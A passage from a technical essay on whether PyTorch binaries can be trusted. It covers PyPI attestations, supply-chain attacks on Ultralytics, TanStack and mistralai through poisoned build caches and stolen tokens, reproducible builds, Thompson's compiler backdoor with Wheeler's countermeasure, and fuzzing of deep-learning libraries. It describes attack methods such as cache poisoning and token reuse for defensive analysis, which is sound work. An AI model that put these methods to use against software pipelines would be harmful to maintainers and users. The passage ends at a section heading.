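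PyTorch users can therefore check no further than the hash. Unlike sampleproject, PyTorch has no signed record tying the wheel to a commit.

Common installers don't check attestations by default. When PyPI introduced attestations, Trail of Bits acknowledged that neither pip nor uv verified them, and wrote that signatures protect people only if somebody verifies them. It proposed that installers remember each package's publisher and stop if the publisher changes or the attestation disappears.

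Python's new standard lock file, pylock.toml, can record which repository and workflow a wheel came from, as Python core developer Brett Cannon describes in *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* (snarky.ca, March 2026). Developers still need extra code to compare this record with PyPI, or have to read the file themselves. Cannon advises them to be suspicious if the publisher's details vanish when they update a package. This is good advice for someone with a handful of dependencies, but few people will check hundreds by eye. SLSA suggests that a trusted organisation could check many attestations and publish one signed summary, which would save users most of the work.

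### PyPI's own security

Most users therefore rely on PyPI to do the checking, and an attacker who broke into PyPI could serve them a malicious file with a matching hash. External auditors have examined PyPI's security twice, in 2023 and 2026. PyPI reports that Trail of Bits found 14 problems in the second audit, two of them severe. PyPI fixed 12 and accepted the other two for now.

In one of the two serious cases, any member of an organisation on PyPI could invite someone to become an owner. In the other, a team kept its access to a project after the project moved to another organisation. PyPI searched its records and found no past transfer that had left anyone with such access.

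PyPI's Trusted Publishing had a medium-severity flaw. PyPI is supposed to accept each identity token only once, so it keeps a list of used tokens. But it removed each token from the list five seconds after the token expired, while it went on accepting expired tokens for 30 seconds. An attacker who had copied a token could have reused it in the 25 seconds between.

One of the accepted problems may affect people who scan packages for malware. A wheel contains a list of its dependencies, and the uploader gives PyPI a separate list, but PyPI doesn't compare the two. pip reads the wheel's list, while some security tools read the uploader's. An attacker could therefore add a dependency only to the wheel's list, so that pip installs it but those tools miss it. PyPI considers the risk fairly low and says a proper fix would require large changes to its database.

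The audit is good evidence that PyPI takes security seriously, and it led to specific fixes. But Trail of Bits had helped design Trusted Publishing and attestations, so it was partly reviewing its own work. The audit also covered only PyPI's software, so it doesn't show whether the packages are safe.

### Ultralytics, December 2024

Ultralytics, a computer-vision package, is a useful test because it already had Trusted Publishing and attestations before the attack. Over a few days, attackers used two different methods to publish four malicious versions that mined cryptocurrency.

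The attackers began by proposing a code change from a branch with a command hidden in its name. One of the project's workflows ran code from outsiders' proposals with too many privileges, which let the attackers plant files in the build cache, where GitHub keeps material to speed up later builds. When the project's real publishing workflow next ran, it took the planted files from the cache and built them into the wheel, while the source code on GitHub stayed clean.

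The project's own pipeline released versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 this way, and both had valid attestations. According to PyPI's timeline, reproduced in *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning* (Gooding, 2024), the first was available for over 12 hours and the second for one hour. Versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 followed about a day and a half later. They had no attestations, because the attackers uploaded them directly with an old PyPI token that the project had failed to cancel after adopting Trusted Publishing. Nesbitt says the pipeline also used a stored token to upload the first two versions, but PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) is more reliable on this point because it draws on the attestations and Sigstore's log.

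Glenn Jocher, the head of Ultralytics, said the attack had "bypassed PyPI provenance signing". William Woodruff of Trail of Bits rightly replied that nothing had been bypassed, because the pipeline had produced valid attestations and PyPI had correctly verified them. But this also means that a valid attestation guarantees little. If pip had required attestations from Ultralytics, it would have blocked 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 but installed the other two malicious releases.

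Users discovered the attack when they noticed that the code on PyPI differed from the code on GitHub and that their processors were running at full load. The attestations hadn't revealed it, but they helped investigators afterwards. Investigators could tell from them that the first two versions had come through the pipeline, so the malicious code had to be in the repository or had entered during the build. The attestations' signed timestamps and exact source reference then supported the theory of a poisoned cache. For the later versions, the missing attestations and the lack of repository activity pointed to a stolen token.

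### When the pipeline itself is compromised

Adnan Khan, one of the two researchers who got into PyTorch's build machines, had warned about poisoned caches before the Ultralytics attack. He argues that an attestation ties a file to a build job and a commit but can't show that the job was clean. Users can read the workflow and refuse a package if the instructions look unsafe, but they can't see what was in the cache.

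Nesbitt adds that Trusted Publishing makes the pipeline a more important target, because the pipeline's identity has replaced the password. Signing is the last step of a release, so an attacker can interfere at any earlier step and still get a genuine signature. His scan found 1,348 Python repositories with the combination of weaknesses this kind of cache attack needs. That is an upper limit, since the scan couldn't detect protections maintainers had switched on in GitHub's settings.

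Attackers used the same method on a larger scale in May 2026. They poisoned a cache belonging to TanStack, a family of JavaScript packages, took an identity token from the build machine's memory and published 84 malicious files. The attestations were valid and named the correct repository and workflow, so a user who checked both would have accepted the files.

The SLSA project replies that level 3 would have blocked the poisoned cache, and that TanStack's build system didn't meet it. This is a fair defence, but it depends on users knowing which level a build system has actually reached, and several reports on the attack described the malicious packages as having level 3 attestations. SLSA also concedes that even level 3 doesn't cover the unsafe workflow setting that let the attackers in, or malicious code that a project accepts into its source.

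The May attacks also reached PyPI, where somebody published a malicious version of mistralai, the Python library for using Mistral's models. Nesbitt attributes the upload to a poisoned cache and a stolen identity token. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mistralai package* states instead that the upload bypassed the normal pipeline and that the repository had no matching commit or release run. A missing attestation could have alerted users only if the advisory's account is correct.

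Supporters of provenance also argue that it speeds up detection and tracing even when it doesn't prevent an attack. The evidence is stronger for tracing. Investigators of the Ultralytics attack could narrow down the cause within days, and a public log survives even if an attacker deletes the pipeline's own records, as LiteLLM's attacker did in October 2026. On detection, the SLSA project notes that both TanStack runs that published malware had ended in failure, so an alert for releases from failed runs could have caught them within minutes. Standard tools for checking SLSA records don't check whether the run failed, and an attacker could avoid such an alert by letting the run finish normally. An independent rebuild from the recorded commit would be harder to evade, because a clean build wouldn't contain the files from the poisoned cache.

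## Checking the binary against the source: reproducible builds

The Reproducible Builds project and Linux distributions that compile their packages from source, such as Debian and Guix, hold that a signature only moves trust to the signer. Someone who accepts a signed wheel still has to trust that the signer's build machine was clean. In the attacks on Ultralytics and TanStack, the projects' own pipelines signed malicious files. The alternative is for independent parties to compile the published source and compare the result with the official file. If the two are identical, users don't have to trust whoever built the official one.

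Independent rebuilds make an attack much harder. If an attacker has a 10% chance of breaking into any one build system, and users accept a file only when the official build and two independent rebuilds agree, the attacker has to get the same change into all three. The chance of that is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. One honest rebuilder is enough to expose the difference, and one successful rebuild benefits everyone whose copy has the same hash. But the calculation assumes that the three break-ins are independent. If all three builders use the same compiler, an attacker who tampers with it can compromise all three builds at once.

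### The bit-for-bit test

A build is reproducible if compiling the same source in the same build environment gives bit-identical output, a definition heise online's *Debian 14* also uses. Whoever rebuilds the software checks this by comparing the hashes of the two output files.

The test is strict because changing a single bit can reverse a security check. On ordinary PC processors, for example, the short instructions for "jump if equal" and "jump if not equal" differ by one bit. If rebuilders ignored small differences, somebody would have to judge which ones were harmless. But many harmless things also change the output, so a mismatch is a reason to investigate, not proof of tampering.

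The comparison covers only the wheel, not the numbers it computes or the code that torch.compile later generates on the user's machine.

### What makes two builds differ

A wheel is a zip archive, which stores a modification time for every file in it, and programs can also embed their compilation date in their code, so two builds an hour apart will differ. The usual remedy is the SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH setting, which gives the build tools a fixed date to use instead of the clock. Debian's *Bug#1115701* (2025) reproduces Debian's compile command for PyTorch, which includes one option that warns about embedded dates and another that removes the name of the build folder.

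Compilers and linkers often write folder names into their output, so a build in `/home/anna/pytorch` can differ from one in `/build/pytorch`. Debian fixed such a case in PyTorch in September 2023. PyTorch's companion audio library had the same problem, and Cascadian (2025) proposed a one-option change that makes the library's compiled files refer to their own location instead of the build folder.

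Build order causes differences too, because an operating system may list the files in a folder in any order. One of PyTorch's scripts processed its Vulkan shaders (small programs for graphics processors) in the order the system listed them. On 1 June, Debian (2026) added a patch that sorts the shaders before processing them.

Two days earlier, Debian had removed another obstacle, a compiler option called `-gsplit-dwarf` that separates out debugging information. The option made the compiler generate a random identifier on every run, which affected the build number of each compiled library. As a result, three of PyTorch's libraries, including its main CPU library, differed in every build. The option was there only to save memory during linking, and Debian's current linkers didn't need it.

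Different versions of compilers and dependencies usually produce different machine code, and sometimes the build fails. When Debian recompiled all its packages in September 2025, PyTorch 2.6.0 failed to build because Gloo, a library for communication between machines, had changed one of its functions. Rebuilders therefore need a record of the exact versions of the tools and libraries used in the original build, which Debian keeps in a "buildinfo" file.

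The last common obstacle is tuning for a particular processor. A compiler can detect the machine it is running on and use instructions that only newer processors have, so the same source gives different files on different machines. PyTorch can avoid this by including several versions of a routine and choosing among them when the program runs, so the file can be the same everywhere. Guix keeps these versions for AVX2 and AVX-512, two sets of instructions for processing many numbers at once.

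### Debian's and Guix's packages

Debian's release team announced in *bits from the release team* (2026) that it now blocks new packages that nobody can reproduce, and existing ones that have stopped being reproducible, from "testing", the collection that becomes the next stable version. Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing* dates the rule to 9 May. An undated count by Reproducible Builds found that 36,485 packages for the next Debian version, or 95.4%, built reproducibly on standard 64-bit Intel and AMD processors (amd64). Another 3.3% gave differing results and 0.9% didn't compile.

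PyTorch has passed this kind of test. Reproducible Builds' *pytorch* lists Debian's package of version 2.6.0 as reproducible on amd64 on 15 March 2025. The project compiles each package twice on its own machines, under different conditions, and compares the results. This is good evidence that PyTorch can be built reproducibly, at least without GPU support, but it doesn't check the file that Debian's users download. The new rule relies on a separate service, reproduce.debian.net, which Debian uses to rebuild the published packages.

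The result also applies to only one version on one type of processor. An earlier test of version 1.7.1 on 32-bit ARM processors ran out of time, and version 2.12.0 needed the two repairs of May and June 2026. Version 2.12.1 entered testing on 14 July, according to Debian's *pytorch* page, but from 19 July the page carried the warning "Fails to build during reproducibility testing", which was still there on 22 September. The text under that heading shows that the warning can also mean differing results, so the cause is unclear. The page also doesn't show whether the package passed the rebuild check behind the new rule. The clearest pass for PyTorch is therefore still the one from March 2025.

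One bundled library can make a much larger build unreproducible. Courtès reported in *bug#50672* (September 2021) that builds of Guix's PyTorch 1.9.0 package differed in a single file, `libtorch_cpu.so`, which contains most of PyTorch's CPU code. PyTorch's developers traced the problem to NNPACK, a library of neural-network routines bundled with PyTorch. After Guix moved NNPACK into a separate package, PyTorch was reproducible but NNPACK was not. The contributor zimoun (2021) repeated the check three days later with the same result.

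Separating the two libraries let rebuilders verify most of the code. But Guix's PyTorch still used NNPACK, which its users couldn't check this way. According to Guix's *python-pytorch 2.0.1* page, that version also still lacked GPU support, which most users want.

### Chainguard's rebuilt wheels

Chainguard, which sells hardened copies of open-source software, compiles PyTorch wheels with GPU support from source. According to Chainguard's *This Shit is Hard*, the company aimed to match the features and test results of the official wheels. It does not claim that the bytes are identical, which would be very unlikely because it uses its own compiler and build system.

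The account details how much of a PyTorch build depends on the build environment. Chainguard's first wheels crashed before any tests ran. PyTorch's build had automatically included a copy of OpenBLAS, a linear algebra library, that happened to be on the build machine. That copy clashed with the one in NumPy, a numerical library that PyTorch users often have installed. Another dependency, the Triton compiler, needed its own copy of the LLVM compiler tools, built from one specific commit.

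Testing was also expensive. Running all of PyTorch's tests once on a single GPU took more than 30 hours. Chainguard wanted to test both its own wheels and the official ones for four versions of Python and three of CUDA, which meant 24 runs and more than 720 hours. On machines with eight GPUs, that would have cost $22,564 for each PyTorch release. The company used cheaper GPUs and didn't run the full tests on every combination. Even so, the tests exposed at least three differences between its wheels and the official ones that it might otherwise have missed.

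Chainguard's customers get some protection, because an intruder on PyTorch's build machines couldn't alter wheels that Chainguard compiles elsewhere. But the customers have to trust Chainguard instead. Chainguard's work also can't confirm that the official wheel is clean, since a wheel containing a hidden program that steals passwords could pass every numerical test.

### Can anyone reproduce the official wheel?

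No one appears to have publicly documented rebuilding an official PyTorch wheel byte for byte. Debian's result doesn't show whether that is possible, because Debian compiles a different product. Its package of version 2.12.1 has 17 patches, omits some of the code that PyTorch bundles, uses Debian's own copies of many libraries and doesn't support NVIDIA GPUs.

*Need some help replicating the Python wheel for 2.0.0+cu117*, a 2023 thread on PyTorch's developer forum, illustrates the difficulty of reproducing an official build. A developer wanted a wheel identical to the official one for PyTorch 2.0.0 except for a small fix. After a three-hour build, the wheel lacked several libraries, most of them for CUDA. A PyTorch developer explained that the official build used scripts from a separate repository to unpack the finished wheel, copy in more libraries, repack it and correct its list of files.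 The first developer got a suitable wheel only after patching some of those scripts, and didn't report comparing it bit by bit with the official one.

In snarky.ca's *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI*, Brett Cannon explains that a wheel has no standard record of where its source code is and usually doesn't list the tools that built it. A Python standard called PEP 770 lets a wheel include a list of software components, and build tools could add themselves to that list automatically. Cannon thinks this could work without extra effort from the people who publish packages. Someone rebuilding the wheel would fetch the recorded source, install the recorded tools and start the build through the entry point that Python projects already declare.

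That should work well for simple packages, but it would not have reproduced the official PyTorch 2.0.0 wheel, because the scripts that added the missing libraries ran after the standard build had finished. Another problem, described in Reproducible Builds' *Collaborative Working Sessions*, notes from a 2025 meeting, is that GitHub's build machines come with a lot of software that changes over time, so the same workflow can run in a different environment a few months later.

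Cannon also suggests that trusted organisations could tell PyPI when they have reproduced a file. PyPI would display their names beside it, and installers could prefer such files. Companies that already rebuild packages for themselves could contribute their results with little extra work. Users would still be relying on someone else's report, but anyone with enough computing time could check it, which is not true of a signer's claim that a build machine was clean. OSS Rebuild, a project started by Google, already tries to find the right source for packages on PyPI and publishes attestations for its rebuilds.

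### Closed libraries from NVIDIA and Intel

Even a perfect rebuild of PyTorch would leave out some of the code that does the most computation. NVIDIA distributes cuBLAS and cuDNN only as compiled files, which pip downloads separately from PyTorch's official wheel. Chainguard follows the same arrangement and also takes Intel's MKL library as Intel supplies it. If two rebuilders' copies of an NVIDIA file match, they have confirmed that NVIDIA gave them both the same file, but neither has checked what is in it.

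The same applies to much of the GPU driver. PyTorch's builds can include GPU code in an intermediate form called PTX, which NVIDIA's driver turns into machine instructions on the user's computer. In that case, a closed program generates the final code, which isn't in the wheel.

Some GPU components are open source. Chainguard compiles NCCL, NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs, from source for its own builds. AMD publishes most of the source for ROCm, its counterpart to CUDA, so fully rebuilding the AMD version of a framework is more realistic than rebuilding the NVIDIA version. Debian's developers compiled an AMD version in July 2026, but they had to drop support for one generation of AMD graphics cards, which crashed the compiler, and leave out two fast attention routines, which needed a library Debian doesn't have. They were still repairing the build a week later. In August,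 they noted that the NVIDIA version was missing dependencies.

For now, users who want to rebuild everything have to run PyTorch on a CPU with open-source math libraries. This is practical for small models and for checking results, but far too slow for training large ones.

### A backdoor in the compiler

Rebuilders can all be honest and still produce the same infected file if their compiler is infected. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained how in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*:

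1. The attacker changes the compiler's source code so that whenever the compiler processes the login program, it adds a secret password.
2. The attacker adds a second change, so that whenever the compiler processes its own source code, it inserts both changes into the new compiler.
3. The attacker compiles this source once, installs the resulting compiler and restores the original source.

The source code of the login program and the compiler is now clean. But anyone who uses the installed compiler to build a new one from the clean source gets another infected compiler, which again adds the password to the login program. Reading the source will never reveal the attack. An infected compiler could remove an array-size check from one PyTorch kernel, and every rebuild with that compiler would have the same hash.

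David A. Wheeler's answer is diverse double-compiling, which he set out most fully in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009). Using it to check a compiler, A, whose source code is S, requires a second compiler, T, preferably from unrelated developers.

1. Compile S with A. The result should be identical to A, which shows that the build is reproducible.
2. Compile S with T to get a new compiler, X. X will differ from A byte for byte, because T generates different machine code. But it should behave as S specifies, and so should A if it is clean.
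3. Compile S with X to get another compiler, Y. Since X should generate the same code as a clean A, Y should be identical to A.
4. Compare Y with A.

An infected A contains code that doesn't come from S. A wasn't used to make Y, so Y lacks that code and the comparison fails. The attack could stay hidden only if T inserted the same backdoor while compiling S.

T therefore has to compile S correctly, but it doesn't have to be trustworthy in general. Wheeler's proof also assumes that S always compiles to the same output under the same conditions, and that the computer and the program that compares the files give correct results. He tested the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small Lisp compiler he had deliberately infected, and it detected the infected one.

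This convincingly answers Thompson for open compilers such as GCC, which Debian uses for PyTorch's C++ code. Outsiders can't apply it to NVIDIA's compiler for CUDA code, because NVIDIA doesn't publish the full source. And if the attacker has left the backdoor in S, both compilers will reproduce it.

### Is provenance still necessary?

In May 2026, two open-source developers, Emmanuel Bourg and Piotr Karwasz, argued on a mailing list about whether a signed record of who built a file is necessary if anyone can rebuild the file and get the same bytes. Bourg (2026) called such records "a lot of paperwork for little benefit" because no automated system yet used them except to verify the records themselves. He suggested that each person voting on a release should build it and report the hash, or that an automated process should check every change to the code.

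Karwasz agreed that once a build is reproducible, trust in the binary no longer depends on who built it. But users learn that a build is reproducible only after somebody has taken the time to rebuild it, and a provenance record lets them decide before then. He also expected software could later use the records to repeat builds automatically.

They also disagreed about which settings rebuilders should have to match. If the output depends on the build machine's time zone, Karwasz would record the time zone, since a machine with the same settings can still reproduce the build. Bourg would remove the dependence, as Debian requires. Removing it is better where possible, because rebuilders then have one less setting to match. But nobody can remove the effect of the compiler version, so builders still have to keep some record of their tools.

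Bourg's proposal suits a small project whose volunteers can compile a release in minutes. PyTorch publishes 28 wheels per release, and the GPU build described on the forum took three hours, so most users will have to decide whether to install a release before anyone has rebuilt it. Rebuilders also need to know which commit to start from. Existing attestations can help identify it, but according to the notes from the 2025 meeting, they were designed for a different purpose, and a rebuild also needs the details of the build environment.

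### Faithful builds of bad source

A rebuild can't show that the source code is safe. Rebuilding the 73 Microsoft projects, for example, would only have reproduced the malware in their source.

The value of a matching rebuild also depends on which copy of the source the rebuilder uses. The attacker who backdoored xz hid part of the backdoor in the repository as test data, but put the instructions that activated it only in the project's release archives. Distributions compiled xz from those archives, so repeated builds could match and all contain the backdoor. Comparing the archives with the repository would have revealed the extra instructions.

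Accidental faults also survive a rebuild. In September 2026, Debian listed ten open security issues in its package of PyTorch 2.12.1. One is disputed and may not be real, but four involve memory corruption. Any faithful rebuild of that source would have the same faults.

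## Searching for faults by automated testing

Signatures and rebuilds can't reveal the maintainers' own mistakes, so researchers who test frameworks argue that trust should come from searching for them systematically. Their main method is fuzzing, in which a program generates a very large number of inputs, runs the software on them and checks for failures. On this view, a framework that has survived years of fuzzing deserves more trust than one that only has a valid signature.

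Automated testing runs the finished product, so it can find faults even in code that outsiders cannot read. For example, *GPU-Fuzz* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reported a faulty memory write in cuSPARSE, a closed-source NVIDIA library that PyTorch uses for matrices consisting mostly of zeros. A good report includes an input that makes the framework fail, so anyone can check the fault without having to trust the tester. The project can then run the same input on every later version, which is valuable when thousands of changes go into each release.

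### How a fuzzer tests one operation

To fuzz a framework, testers write a harness, a small program that turns the fuzzer's random bytes into valid arguments, calls an operation and examines the result. Most operations accept only tensors with certain shapes and types, so without a harness they would reject nearly every input and the fuzzer would test little except the input checks.

Writing a harness by hand for each of a thousand operations would take too long. Qin, Naziri and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Testing Deep Learning Library APIs*, had a language model write them from each operation's documentation, a template and some helper functions. Their tool, FlashFuzz, passes the harnesses to libFuzzer, a general-purpose fuzzer that supplies the bytes. One of their examples is `torch.fmod`, which returns the remainder after division:

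1. The harness divides the first byte by 12, the number of data types it supports, and uses the remainder to choose a type. The byte 19 leaves 7, the code for 32-bit floating-point numbers.
2. It divides the second byte by 4 to get the number of dimensions. The byte 10 leaves 2, so the tensor will be a table.
3. It reads two groups of four bytes and divides each by 16. The remainders are 3 and 4, so the table has three rows and four columns.
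4. It turns the next 48 bytes into the 12 numbers of the table.
5. It calls the operation and checks for a crash or a wrong result.

libFuzzer then changes some of the bytes and tries again. If the first byte becomes 20, for instance, the harness produces 8-bit integers instead. libFuzzer also records which branches of the code each input reaches. It keeps any input that reaches a new branch and makes further changes to it, so the search gradually gets into parts of the code that random inputs would rarely reach. In `torch.fmod`, FlashFuzz found a large negative number that crashed the program, and PyTorch's developers confirmed the fault.

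Some operations have rules that connect their arguments. For example, in TensorFlow's two-dimensional convolution, the input and filter must both have four dimensions, and one dimension of the filter must match the number of channels in the input. The harness fills in the fixed values and copies the matching ones from one argument to the other. This works better for TensorFlow, where over 90% of FlashFuzz's inputs were valid, than for PyTorch, where about two-thirds were valid.

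GPU-Fuzz uses equations instead. For a convolution, the output size depends on the input size H, the padding P, the spacing D, the filter size K and the step S:

output size = (H + 2P − D(K − 1) − 1) / S + 1

A constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of equations, might choose H = 128, P = 1, D = 1, K = 5 and S = 1, which gives an output size of 126. Solvers tend to return similar answers each time, so GPU-Fuzz excludes the values it has already used. The equations are precise but take a long time to write. Two of the researchers spent about a month on 45 rules for 13 operators.

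### Deciding whether a result is wrong

A test oracle is a rule for telling right results from wrong ones. The simplest oracle is a crash, because a tester can recognise one without knowing the correct answer. Projects disagree about which crashes count as vulnerabilities, but few would consider a crash on valid input correct behaviour.

Many memory errors don't cause a crash. A kernel can write past the end of its array and overwrite other data while the program keeps running. GPU-Fuzz therefore runs every test under compute-sanitizer, an NVIDIA tool that checks each memory access on the GPU. This revealed one such error in PyTorch's transposed convolution, an operation that enlarges its input. The code counted the output's elements in a 64-bit integer and then copied the count into a 32-bit one, which can't hold more than 2,147,483,647. A very large step size pushed the count past that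 limit, so PyTorch started the kernel with the wrong number of threads, and some of them wrote outside the reserved memory.

Neither oracle can detect a wrong number. To find one, testers often use differential testing, which means running the same calculation in two ways, such as on a CPU and a GPU or in two frameworks, and comparing the results. If both versions contain the same mistake, their results will match and the test will miss it. Two frameworks are less likely to share a mistake, but they handle errors and unusual inputs differently, so more of the differences will be harmless.

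A third comparison is between ordinary execution and torch.compile. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that should have returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 on six successive calls. The compiled version returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5, because the compiler failed to detect that a stored value had changed and reused an old version of the code. Most fuzzers compile a model and run it once, so they would have missed this fault.

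Testers can also check a mathematical relation that every correct result must satisfy. For example, a × b should equal b × a. This needs no second implementation, but the tester has to know that the relation holds. In *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had a language model adapt this test from multiplication to `fmod`, which calculates the remainder of a division. The new test was wrong, because `fmod(7, 3)` is 1 and `fmod(3, 7)` is 3. Their tool detected the mistake and discarded the test. A more general relation can be used to check gradients. A tester can change an input slightly, measure how much the output changes, and compare this with the gradient that the framework calculated.

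### From CRADLE to IvySyn

The early tool CRADLE ran whole models on different backends (the parts of a framework that carry out the computation) and compared the outputs. It had little ability to generate new tests. Later tools modified the models, but whole models still tend to leave out less common operations.

In 2022, FreeFuzz tested operations one at a time. It ran code from open-source projects, recorded the arguments each operation received, and varied them. In 2023, TitanFuzz used one language model to write short programs that called the framework and another to rewrite parts of them. IvySyn, published the same year, tested the C++ routines directly. C++ code states the type of every argument, so IvySyn didn't have to infer types, as it would have in Python. IvySyn translated any input that caused a crash into a Python call to show that an ordinary user could trigger the fault.

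FlashFuzz also tests the C++ code, but adds the coverage measurements that IvySyn lacked. In ten minutes per operation, it produced 535 times as many inputs for TensorFlow as TitanFuzz, which needs a language model for every new input. But Qin and colleagues found that the two tools differed only marginally in how much of TensorFlow's kernel code they reached, so the number of inputs is a poor measure of how thorough a search was.

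### What recent searches found

Four recent studies tested different parts of the frameworks.

| Study | Tool | What it tested | New faults reported | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | FlashFuzz | 1,151 of 1,576 PyTorch operations and 662 of 1,452 in TensorFlow | 42 | Developers confirmed 41 and had fixed 8 |
| Li and colleagues | GPU-Fuzz | 13 operators in PyTorch, TensorFlow and PaddlePaddle | 13 | Developers confirmed 12 and had fixed 1 |
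| Zhang and colleagues | TransFuzz | 2,421 PyTorch functions, plus tests of TensorFlow and MindSpore | 79 | 12 received CVE numbers |
| Li and colleagues | AlignGuard | torch.compile | 23 | Developers confirmed all 23 and had fixed 10 |

FlashFuzz covered 73% of the PyTorch operations on its list and 46% of the TensorFlow ones. Most of the rest failed because the harness the language model wrote didn't compile. The researchers then ran each harness for eight hours on recent versions of the frameworks. They sent developers 47 reports. One was a duplicate, and PyTorch's developers rejected four. This is a good record for an automated tool, but the researchers had to spend 10 to 30 minutes checking each suspected fault by hand before deciding whether to report it.

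One of the PyTorch faults shows that valid input can make a program fail even when the arithmetic is correct. The function `torch.combinations` lists the possible selections from a set of values. There are 184,756 ways to select 10 items from 11 values if repeats are allowed and order is ignored. But PyTorch first built all 11¹⁰ ordered selections, about 26 billion, and then removed the duplicates, so the program ran out of memory or hung. An attacker who can choose the arguments could use such a fault to stop a service.

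The GPU-Fuzz paper concludes that most of its 13 faults were silent memory errors, but its list labels only five that way. All five were in PyTorch 2.3.1, which was already old when the researchers tested it. The paper also compares GPU-Fuzz with NNSmith, a fuzzer that generates whole models. In four-hour runs, GPU-Fuzz found an average of 26 memory errors and NNSmith none, while NNSmith found 293 inconsistent results and GPU-Fuzz none. These figures presumably count failed tests, not distinct faults, since GPU-Fuzz found only 13 faults in the whole study, but they show that the two methods find different kinds of errors.

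TransFuzz used a language model to analyse 7,466 past PyTorch issues and extract the faulty function, the conditions that triggered the fault and a check that would reveal it. It then looked for functions that do a similar job and had a model adapt the test to them. For example, a PyTorch function that checks whether an NVIDIA GPU supports a certain number format had once failed on machines without a GPU. TransFuzz found a similar fault in the corresponding function for another type of processor. The whole search on PyTorch cost about $89 in model fees.

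Of the 79 faults, 48 were crashes and 31 were silent. Comparing CPU and GPU results would have exposed only one of the silent ones, and 23 had been in PyTorch for more than three years. But Zhang and colleagues use "silent" broadly. Seven of the 31 were misleading messages and 14 were miscellaneous malfunctions, such as random-number settings that did not work properly in compiled code. Only a few were wrong numerical results. The tool's reports of silent faults needed checking, since about 29% were false alarms.

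AlignGuard made small changes to existing tests of torch.compile, based on what had caused earlier faults. PyTorch's developers marked 14 of its 23 findings as high priority. The compiler is a sensible target because it gave wrong results in 57 of the 296 high-priority PyTorch issues that Li and colleagues counted in the year to April 2025.

### How much difference to allow

Testers can set the tolerance for comparing two kernels by estimating the expected rounding error, but these estimates are not much help for long sums in 16-bit arithmetic.

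In the usual 16-bit format, one rounding changes a number by at most one part in 2,048, or 2⁻¹¹. Mathematicians call this limit the unit roundoff. Suppose a kernel adds 4,096 positive numbers. In the worst case, every addition is off by the full amount in the same direction, and the relative error is about

4,096 × 2⁻¹¹ = 2.

This is 200% of the correct sum. A test with that tolerance would accept an answer of zero, so the worst-case bound is useless here.

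Rounding errors usually go in both directions and partly cancel out. If they are independent, the total grows only with the square root of the number of terms:

√4,096 × 2⁻¹¹ = 64 / 2,048 ≈ 0.03.

A tolerance of 3% is more reasonable, but a kernel that follows the rules of the arithmetic can still exceed it. If all 4,096 numbers are 1 and the kernel adds them one at a time in 16 bits, the total stops at 2,048, because 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048. The result is half the correct total, and the square-root estimate fails because all the errors are in the same direction.

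A real fault may have a much smaller effect. Suppose a kernel adds the numbers in blocks of 32 and mistakenly skips the last block. For 4,096 ones it returns 4,064, which is wrong by 0.8%. This error would pass a test with a 3% tolerance. It would also pass FlashFuzz's comparison of CPU and GPU results, which allows a relative difference of 1% plus a small fixed amount.

Summing in 32 bits, as autocast does, allows a much tighter test. The unit roundoff is then 2⁻²⁴, so the worst-case error for 4,096 terms is 0.024%, and rounding the total to 16 bits adds at most another 0.05%. A tester could therefore set the tolerance at 0.1% and catch the missing block, though a kernel that skipped only the last four numbers would still narrowly pass.

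Choosing better inputs can help more than adjusting the tolerance. The 32-bit floating-point format can represent every whole number up to 16,777,216 exactly. If a tester uses whole numbers small enough that their sums stay within that range, and the kernel adds them in 32 bits, every order of addition gives the same total. The test can then require equality, and a single skipped number will show up unless it is zero. This doesn't test how the kernel handles fractions, overflow or extremely small values, so testers still need a tolerance for those.

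In difficult cases, developers have to judge what is acceptable. PyTorch's developers rejected some FlashFuzz reports because they considered the differences between CPU and GPU results small enough. TransFuzz found a case in which ordinary and compiled execution gave different gradients for an attention routine. The developers first gave it high priority, but after several rounds of discussion concluded that the compiler's optimisations had caused an acceptable numerical difference.

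### A compiler fault that reached Claude's users

In August and September 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models received unusually poor answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes this to three faults. One fault sent requests to the wrong servers. Another, a server misconfiguration, occasionally made models produce Thai or Chinese characters in English answers. The third was a silent error in XLA, the compiler that translates JAX code into instructions for Google's TPU processors.

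A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and then picks one of the more likely ones. Anthropic used an approximate routine to find the likely tokens quickly. Its mistakes were supposed to affect only the least likely tokens, where they would hardly matter. But the compiler fault sometimes made the routine return completely wrong results and leave out the most likely token. This happened only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests the processor handles together).

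Anthropic had seen a related problem in December 2024, when the most likely token sometimes disappeared, and had added a workaround. Its engineers later found a cause. The model calculated probabilities in 16 bits, but the compiler converted some steps to 32 bits, so different parts of the program could assign the highest probability to different tokens. In late August 2025 they corrected this and removed the workaround, not knowing that it had also been hiding the fault in the approximate routine.

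The approximate routine worked correctly on a CPU, so differential testing could have exposed the fault, but only if the testers had tried one of the affected batch sizes. Whether the fault appeared also depended on which operations ran before and after the routine and whether debugging tools were switched on. Checking a mathematical relation would probably have been simpler, since the most likely token should always be among the results, however approximate the rest of the list is. This check could also run continuously on the live servers.

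Anthropic's existing tests mostly measured answer quality, and they missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from a single bad token. User complaints eventually led to the investigation, and Anthropic reversed the change for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September. It then switched to an exact routine, which had become fast enough to use. Anthropic reports that the server mix-up affected up to 16% of one model's requests in the worst hour, but gives no such figure for the compiler fault. It is therefore unclear how much of the decline in quality XLA caused.

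A compiler fault can also ruin training. Li and colleagues cite OLMo, a language model whose training failed to converge because of an error in torch.compile. No crash or warning pointed to the compiler.

### When a search finds nothing

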